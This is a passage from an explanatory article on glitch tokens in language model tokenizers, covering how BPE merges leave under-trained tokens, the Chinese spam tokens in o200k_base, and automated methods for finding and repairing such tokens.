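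The order of merges is much better evidence when there are thousands of merges to compare. Hayase and colleagues took samples of different languages and kinds of text, and looked for the mixture in which each pair BPE merged would have been the most frequent pair at that step. On tokenizers whose training mixture they knew, their estimates were at least a hundred times more accurate than those of simpler methods. They estimate that 99% of the text used to train GPT-2's tokenizer was English, and that 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's was code. The method works for broad categories with available samples, but it does not identify a single website from two neighbouring tokens.

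### 'GoldMagikarp' and 'EStream'

'GoldMagikarp' is token 42202 and ' SolidGoldMagikarp' is token 43453, a gap of 1,251. By Lao Mein's reasoning, the fragment should also have appeared outside the longer string, but neither token occurs in OpenWebText.

Lao Mein's explanation starts with Reddit's layout, which can show a username twice, once by itself and once after 'u/', where it yields the token 'GoldMagikarp'. Lao Mein speculates that the user's posts included at first were only enough to create 'GoldMagikarp', and that the full name became a token after "more of his posts were read later".

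BPE applies each merge to the entire text, rather than reading the text in instalments. But the first half of Lao Mein's explanation is enough to account for the order of the tokens. The count for 'GoldMagikarp' included every appearance of the name, with or without a space in front. The count for ' SolidGoldMagikarp' included only those with a space, so it was lower and the token came later. This is also conjecture, since nobody outside OpenAI has the text, but it doesn't require the text to change while the tokens are being created. 'ertodd' and ' petertodd', which are 963 places apart, may have the same history.

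The zero counts do not contradict this, because a name can be common in the text used for BPE and missing from the training text. A wide gap therefore does not prove that a token is safe.

Lao Mein uses 'EStream' to illustrate the opposite mistake, which is to treat a fragment as only a step towards its parent token when it also has another use. GPT-2 usually continues 'EStream' as 'EStreamControl', which suggests that the model's training data included the fragment outside its apparent parent, 'EStreamFrame'.

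### Lao Mein's doubt about GPT-4

Lao Mein thought glitch tokens could be found in a model of GPT-2's size from the tokenizer alone, but doubted that this approach would be useful for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, because misspellings, line breaks and unusual word forms probably push even the rare fragments over the threshold in these models. Given enough text, a misspelling such as "practitionerr" will appear many times.

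Later evidence mostly agrees for parts of ordinary words. Sun and colleagues class about 8% of the tokens they examined in o200k_base as leftovers of merging, so that tokenizer still contains such fragments. *LiteToken* did not test how GPT-4o handles them, but it gave two Qwen models questions with misspellings chosen to expose such fragments. The smaller model lost 1.78 points and the larger one 0.98 on a 100-point measure of how well their answers matched the correct ones. Removing the fragments from the tokenizer cut the losses to 0.82 and 0.29. These errors are minor compared with the insults and evasions of 2023.

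People rarely misspell strings from program code in ways that give the model practice with the pieces. Land and Bartolo report that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed to handle many under-trained tokens in cl100k_base, including ' ForCanBeConverted'. This token looks like a fragment too, because Qwen's vocabulary, which extends cl100k_base, also has ' ForCanBeConvertedToF'.

They also showed that a vocabulary can be enough to find candidates when a model's weights are secret. For Anthropic's Claude 2, they looked for long tokens contained in longer ones, and found 'CandidateFaciNum' inside 'iCandidateFaciNum' and 'BFrontend' inside 'DVBFrontend'. Some of the candidates caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which appears to use a different tokenizer.

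## Why rare tokens cause errors, in GPT-2 and in later models

The usual explanation for glitch tokens is that they appear too rarely in the model's training text. Training adjusts the embeddings of the tokens in that text, so a token that hardly ever appears keeps an embedding that the rest of the model has not learned to use. Rumbelow and Watkins, quoted by IFLScience, suggested in 2023 that OpenAI had curated GPT's training text more heavily than the text used to build the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo explain why the effect depends on how a model stores its embeddings.

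### Separate and shared embeddings

A language model looks up an input embedding for each token it is given, and uses an output embedding for each token in its vocabulary to calculate how likely that token is to come next. GPT-J has separate input and output embeddings, while GPT-2 uses the same ones for both.

With separate sets, a token that never appears in the training text gets no useful updates to its input embedding. The embedding keeps its initial value, which is usually small, unless the developers use weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at each step and so moves the embedding towards zero. Either way, the embedding gives the model almost no information about the token.

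Output embeddings change at every step, including those of absent tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and multiplies h by each token's output embedding to get a score, which it converts into a probability. In the simplest form of training, the output embedding of token i then changes by

η (yᵢ − pᵢ) h

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave the token, yᵢ is 1 if the token came next and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. For a token that never comes next, yᵢ is always 0, so every change points away from h. Training therefore pushes the unused tokens in roughly the same direction, and the model learns to give them very low scores.

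GPT-2 also uses these numbers as input embeddings. When somebody types an unused token, the model receives an embedding that training has shaped only to keep that token out of the output. To repeat the token, the model has to give a high score to that same embedding.

Shared embeddings do not explain everything. Rumbelow and Watkins found anomalous tokens near the centre of the vocabulary in the smallest GPT-2, but the same tokens lie far from the centre in GPT2-xl, which also shares its embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins also admitted having no good argument for why a lack of training should put tokens near the centre.

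### Evidence from models with the same vocabulary

Land and Bartolo used this explanation to develop a way of finding under-trained tokens. For models with separate input and output embeddings, they look for the smallest input embeddings. For models where the two are shared, they look for embeddings that point in the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused, such as bytes that never occur in UTF-8. They then take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and try to make the model produce each token with three repetitive prompts. They count a token as confirmed under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in all three.

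They could check the method on OLMo, an open model, because its training data is public. The embedding measures closely followed how often each token appeared in that data, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. When they prompted OLMo with all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were in the top 2% of the method's ranking.

Models that share a vocabulary but learned from different text provide another check:

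| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 | 49 of 999 tested |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX's vocabulary was built from the dataset used to train the model, and the model has very few bad tokens. OLMo uses the same vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has almost eighteen times as many. Phi-2 and GPT-J, which use GPT-2's vocabulary, also have more bad tokens than the GPT-2 models. These models differ in other ways too, but this pattern would be expected if the main cause were a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model.

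' SolidGoldMagikarp' is a confirmed token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. It may still cause errors in GPT-2, because the 1% limit is strict and the prompts repeat the token many times before the model has to produce it.

### Lao Mein's explanation and the Paris prompts

In the comments on *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, Lao Mein proposed that models learn to ignore out-of-place tokens because, in ordinary English text, these are mostly usernames, dividers, spam or encoding errors, which do not help predict the next word. A glitch token in the middle of a sentence therefore has little effect. Problems arise when the rest of the prompt refers to the token, as in 'What is the nature of "ertodd"?' The model then has to base its answer on a token it would normally ignore, and may treat it as missing or mistake random variation for information.

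To illustrate this, Lao Mein asked GPT-2 to continue "Paris is the capital of", with and without a strange token before "capital":

| Inserted token | What GPT-2 made Paris the capital of |
|---|---|
| None | France; the European Union |
| A run of 'ÃÂ' | France; a large Arab country |
| 'ⓘ', common in geology archives | A French province with many mines; "the province of France", followed by a "Montmartre Mine" |
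| 'ertodd' | The world (three times, twice with text about cryptocurrency) |

GPT-2 named France in one of two attempts with the run of 'ÃÂ' and in one of two without it. This is consistent with the model ignoring the run, but nine completions is a very small sample. GPT-2 also put the capital of the European Union in Paris, with a population of about 3,500, and errors this large make small disturbances hard to measure.

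The 'ÃÂ' run is also a poor example of a rare token. The 64-character version alone occurs thousands of times in OpenWebText, so GPT-2 probably had many chances to learn to ignore such runs, which it could not have had with a token that never appeared in its training data.

The token 'ertodd' is part of ' petertodd', the username of a Bitcoin developer. Two of the three 'ertodd' completions turned to cryptocurrency, so GPT-2 had evidently learned what sort of text the token appears in. Lao Mein's explanation is that 'ertodd' is very useful for predicting the text that follows, so the model does not ignore it.

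The two explanations are compatible. Rarity explains why a model has a poor embedding for a token, and Lao Mein's account explains why this can go unnoticed until somebody asks about the token.

### cl100k_base

cl100k_base, the tokenizer OpenAI introduced for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, has about 100,000 tokens. It splits ' SolidGoldMagikarp' into ' Solid', 'Gold', 'Mag', 'ik' and 'arp', which are all common enough to cause no trouble. Most of the other glitch tokens of GPT-2 disappeared in the same way, but new ones took their place.

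In 2023 Adam Yedidia looked through tokens 98,000 to 99,999, near the end of the vocabulary, and asked ChatGPT to repeat or spell those made of ordinary letters. He found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could not repeat 'SmartyHeaderCode', 'APolynomial' or ' davidjl'. GPT-4 mostly responded as if the token were absent, while GPT-3.5 tended to make something up. GPT-4's behaviour fits Lao Mein's idea of ignored tokens, except that GPT-4 ignored the token even when the prompt referred directly to it.

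Many other tokens caused errors only when the model had to spell them. These included names from program code, such as 'edTextBox', and word endings, such as 'innitus' from "tinnitus". A model can repeat a token by copying it from the prompt, but it can spell the token only if it has learned which letters the token contains.

The token ' davidjl' is left over from GPT-2's vocabulary. Willison reports that GPT-4 read it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL", and gives its token number as 23282, which is its number in GPT-2. In cl100k_base, its number is in the range that Yedidia searched.

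Martin Fell followed this up with a wider search in *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens* (2023) and sorted the results into four categories. The tokens with the most variable behaviour, which Fell called "polysemantic", include ' ForCanBeConverted', ' YYSTACK' and ' JSBracketAccess'. Fell put about 20 tokens at a time into a prompt that began "Repeat after me". GPT-3.5 spelled ' JSBracketAccess' differently depending on the context and seemed unable to repeat it.

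A year later, *AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) used an automated search to find tokens that made the model unsure of its next token, using only OpenAI's public interface. It found 413 major and 65 minor anomalies in cl100k_base.

Part of the cause may be a tokenizer rule. Land and Bartolo point out that cl100k_base lets a token begin with a single punctuation mark or a tab, which produced tokens such as '$PostalCodesNL'. A small change in the text before the string makes the tokenizer split it differently, so the full token appears even less often than the string.

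Yedidia suspected that unlikely combinations of tokens matter more than individual tokens. For example, 'innitus' nearly always follows a 't', so a prompt that presents it alone is unlike anything in training. To test the idea, Yedidia built a string by repeatedly adding the token to which GPT-2 assigned the lowest probability, leaving out the known anomalous ones. GPT-2 failed to repeat this string, which began with 'Archdemoniferation', but correctly repeated a random string of letters of about the same length. One string of each kind is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model can also fail on tokens that it normally handles well.

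### Chinese spam in o200k_base

OpenAI released its next tokenizer, o200k_base, with GPT-4o in May 2024. It has about 200,000 tokens. Within days, Tianle Cai published a list of its longest Chinese tokens. According to an MIT Technology Review article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, only three of the first 100 were everyday phrases. Most of the others came from gambling or pornography sites, including the longest, an advertisement for free pornographic videos.

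*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's vocabulary has more than 1,600 tokens with more than two Chinese characters, and that over 23% of them refer to pornography or online gambling. None of the 23 other models in the study had a higher share. The paper also estimates that pages connected with one such token make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

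GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer, as does gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. Outsiders could therefore look for bad tokens without access to GPT-5's weights. In September 2025 Lennart Finke used the gpt-oss embeddings to pick out unusual tokens to try on GPT-5. When asked to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 returned a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam. The model had evidently learned roughly what the token meant but could not reproduce it.

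Finke also asked GPT-5 to translate Chinese tokens and name their language, four times for each token. Of the 49 tokens in the results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Anthropic's Claude 4, which uses a different tokenizer, always answered correctly, so the phrases themselves are not hard to translate.

Words in English have leftovers here too. GPT-4o spelled 'CHANTABILITY', the end of "MERCHANTABILITY", as "Chanceability".

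### The dispute over why the tokens remain

The Chinese spam also came up in the comments on *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*. The writer Gwern thought that either the spam tokens never appeared in training, and so waste space in the vocabulary, or OpenAI trained its models on a great deal of spam. Gwern considered the first more likely, and thought OpenAI had built the vocabulary from uncleaned text, cleaned the text before training, and never looked at the list of tokens.

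One of Gwern's reasons was that researchers had tricked GPT-4 into reproducing text from its training data without reporting much Chinese spam. But that research appeared in November 2023, before GPT-4o, and GPT-4's tokenizer had fairly normal Chinese tokens. Gwern replied that the method would probably still work on GPT-4o and that nobody had reported spam from it since, but the lack of reports is weak evidence unless people were looking for spam.

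Playing devil's advocate, Lao Mein also suggested that the tokens might be useful. A model that reads a spam phrase as one token and ignores it can still learn from the rest of the page, and the spam does not affect the embeddings of the ordinary characters in the phrase. One could test this by training two small models on the same messy text, one with the spam tokens in its vocabulary and one without. Lao Mein reports no such comparison, so the idea remains speculation.

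Lao Mein also doubted that most glitch tokens had been missing from the training data, and promised a post explaining why and describing how the tokens improve performance. As of September 2026, the post was not on Lao Mein's list of posts.

The catalog's zero counts contradict this doubt only for some tokens. Exclusion is the simplest explanation for ' SolidGoldMagikarp' and the other names from the counting forum. It is not needed for ' practition', which is left over from merging, and it is wrong for 'assetsadobe', which GPT-2 could continue correctly. Lao Mein is probably right that exclusion does not explain every glitch token, but it explains some of the most famous ones.

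The gpt-oss embeddings also suggest that some of the spam remained in the training data. About 936 tokens, mostly reserved tokens and unused bytes, have embeddings with a length of around 2, which is typical of tokens that never appear in training. The spam tokens Finke picked out have lengths of around 200, so they presumably did appear, including many that GPT-5 and gpt-oss failed to translate. Finke concluded that the unrecognized tokens had not appeared in training, and had no explanation for why their embeddings were so large.

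Carelessness is still a good explanation for how such tokens enter a vocabulary. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for program code, published the text used to build its tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could trace tokens to their source instead of inferring it from a similar collection. One document that repeated a long piece of placeholder Latin produced several tokens. A list of solutions to a word game produced others, including 'Ostschwizertütsch', a name for eastern Swiss German. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much a single document can add to the count of a pair, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run.

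### Automated searches and repairs

Small embeddings are not a reliable sign in every model, as gpt-oss shows. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, look instead for tokens that make a model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token and measure the entropy of its prediction:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. H is low when the model strongly favours one token and high when it spreads the probability over many.

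Calculating H for the whole vocabulary would take a long time, so the search moves through it in small steps:

1. It starts from one token, calculates H, and finds the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings.
2. It estimates H for each neighbour from the slope of H at the starting token. The estimate is accurate only over short distances, which is why the search stays close.
3. It tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates on three repetition prompts. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails all three.
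4. It moves to whichever of the eight has the highest actual H, and repeats the process.

2,000 guesses found an average of 980 glitch tokens across ten models. Land and Bartolo's method found 886, and GlitchHunter, which looks for clusters of embeddings, found 83. The advantage over Land and Bartolo's method was largest on Llama 2 (532 tokens against 186), but their simpler method did slightly better on Qwen2.5.

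Glitch tokens also appear in newer vocabularies. Willison (2025) describes an exploration in which DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models mistook ' Nameeee' for emoji or a mathematical expression. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten open models, including recent versions of Qwen and Gemma, by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task on 12% to 20% of the tokens, and failed repetition on 7% to 10%.

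These figures are much higher than Land and Bartolo's usual 0.1–1%, but the tests are too different to show that the problem has grown, since a stricter definition of failure gives a lower count. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 glitch tokens in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For Llama 3.1, which has the same parameter count and vocabulary size, Wu and colleagues found 1,164 in 2,000 guesses, and Tang and colleagues counted 11,733 that failed a single repetition prompt.

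Tang and colleagues also tried to repair the tokens without changing the model. They deleted the merges that create glitch tokens, which makes the tokenizer split those strings into smaller pieces. This fixed 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Qwen3.8, but it broke so many normal tokens that the total number of failures rose. For example, without 'rastructure' the tokenizer could no longer build 'Infrastructure'.

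GlitchPatch does not change the tokenizer. It replaces glitch tokens after the tokenizer splits the text. For each glitch token, it tries up to eight other ways of spelling the same string with normal tokens and keeps the one that works best. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average and left the normal tokens unchanged.

The repairs support the usual explanation, since the same letters cause fewer errors when they are split into different tokens. But splitting the glitch tokens into single characters fixed only about half of them in the three models tested. If untrained embeddings were the only problem, almost any split into familiar tokens should have worked. The broader test probably also detects general weaknesses in spelling and counting.

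Evidence about the newest closed models is much weaker. Tang and colleagues say that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they cite a user's bug report about endless repetition for GPT-6 and a forum post for Opus 5. In that post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Hruss (2026) describes typing "see the below" followed by a dash and nothing else, and getting strange replies. Hruss thinks that Claude was filling in an unfinished prompt, which would not require a glitch token.
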